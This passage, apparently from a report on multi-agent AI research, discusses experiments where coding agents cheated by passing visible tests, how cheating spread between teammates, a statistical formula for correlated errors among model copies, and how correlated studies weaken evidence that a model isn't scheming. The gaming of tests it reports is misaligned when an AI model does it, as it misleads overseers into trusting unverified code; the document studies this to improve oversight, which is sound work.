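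Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of their submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had nothing to copy. The difference came from a sentence in the team instructions, that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone were given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Someone who compared the agents' work without knowing about the sentence might have taken their agreement as a sign that the code was right.

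Cheating also spread between agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Isolating agents would prevent this, but it would also stop them from sharing good ideas. Chen and colleagues' agents read each other's results on a shared forum. When the team removed the forum in one experiment on sycophancy, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap, down from 23.3%. The size of this effect is uncertain because the team ran each version only once. A reasonable compromise would be to let agents share ideas while they develop a method but isolate the agents that check it.

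Statisticians have a simple formula for how much correlated errors reduce the value of extra opinions. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the average of n agents' estimates is only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With ρ = 0.2, 100 agents are worth about 4.8 independent ones, and no number of agents is worth more than 5. Copies of one language model share their training, so their errors could easily be more correlated than this. A model used to explain another model must also be trustworthy itself, and asking more copies of it can't establish that.

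Correlation between studies can undermine a safety assessment even if each study is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all support the conclusion that a model isn't scheming but share an assumption about how models work. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% probability that the model is scheming, and each paper would halve the odds if it were independent of the others. Ten independent papers would lower the probability to about 0.1%. But suppose the reader still sees a 20% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence and the probability stays at 50%. The overall probability is then 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 10%, and more papers based on the same assumption would hardly reduce it.
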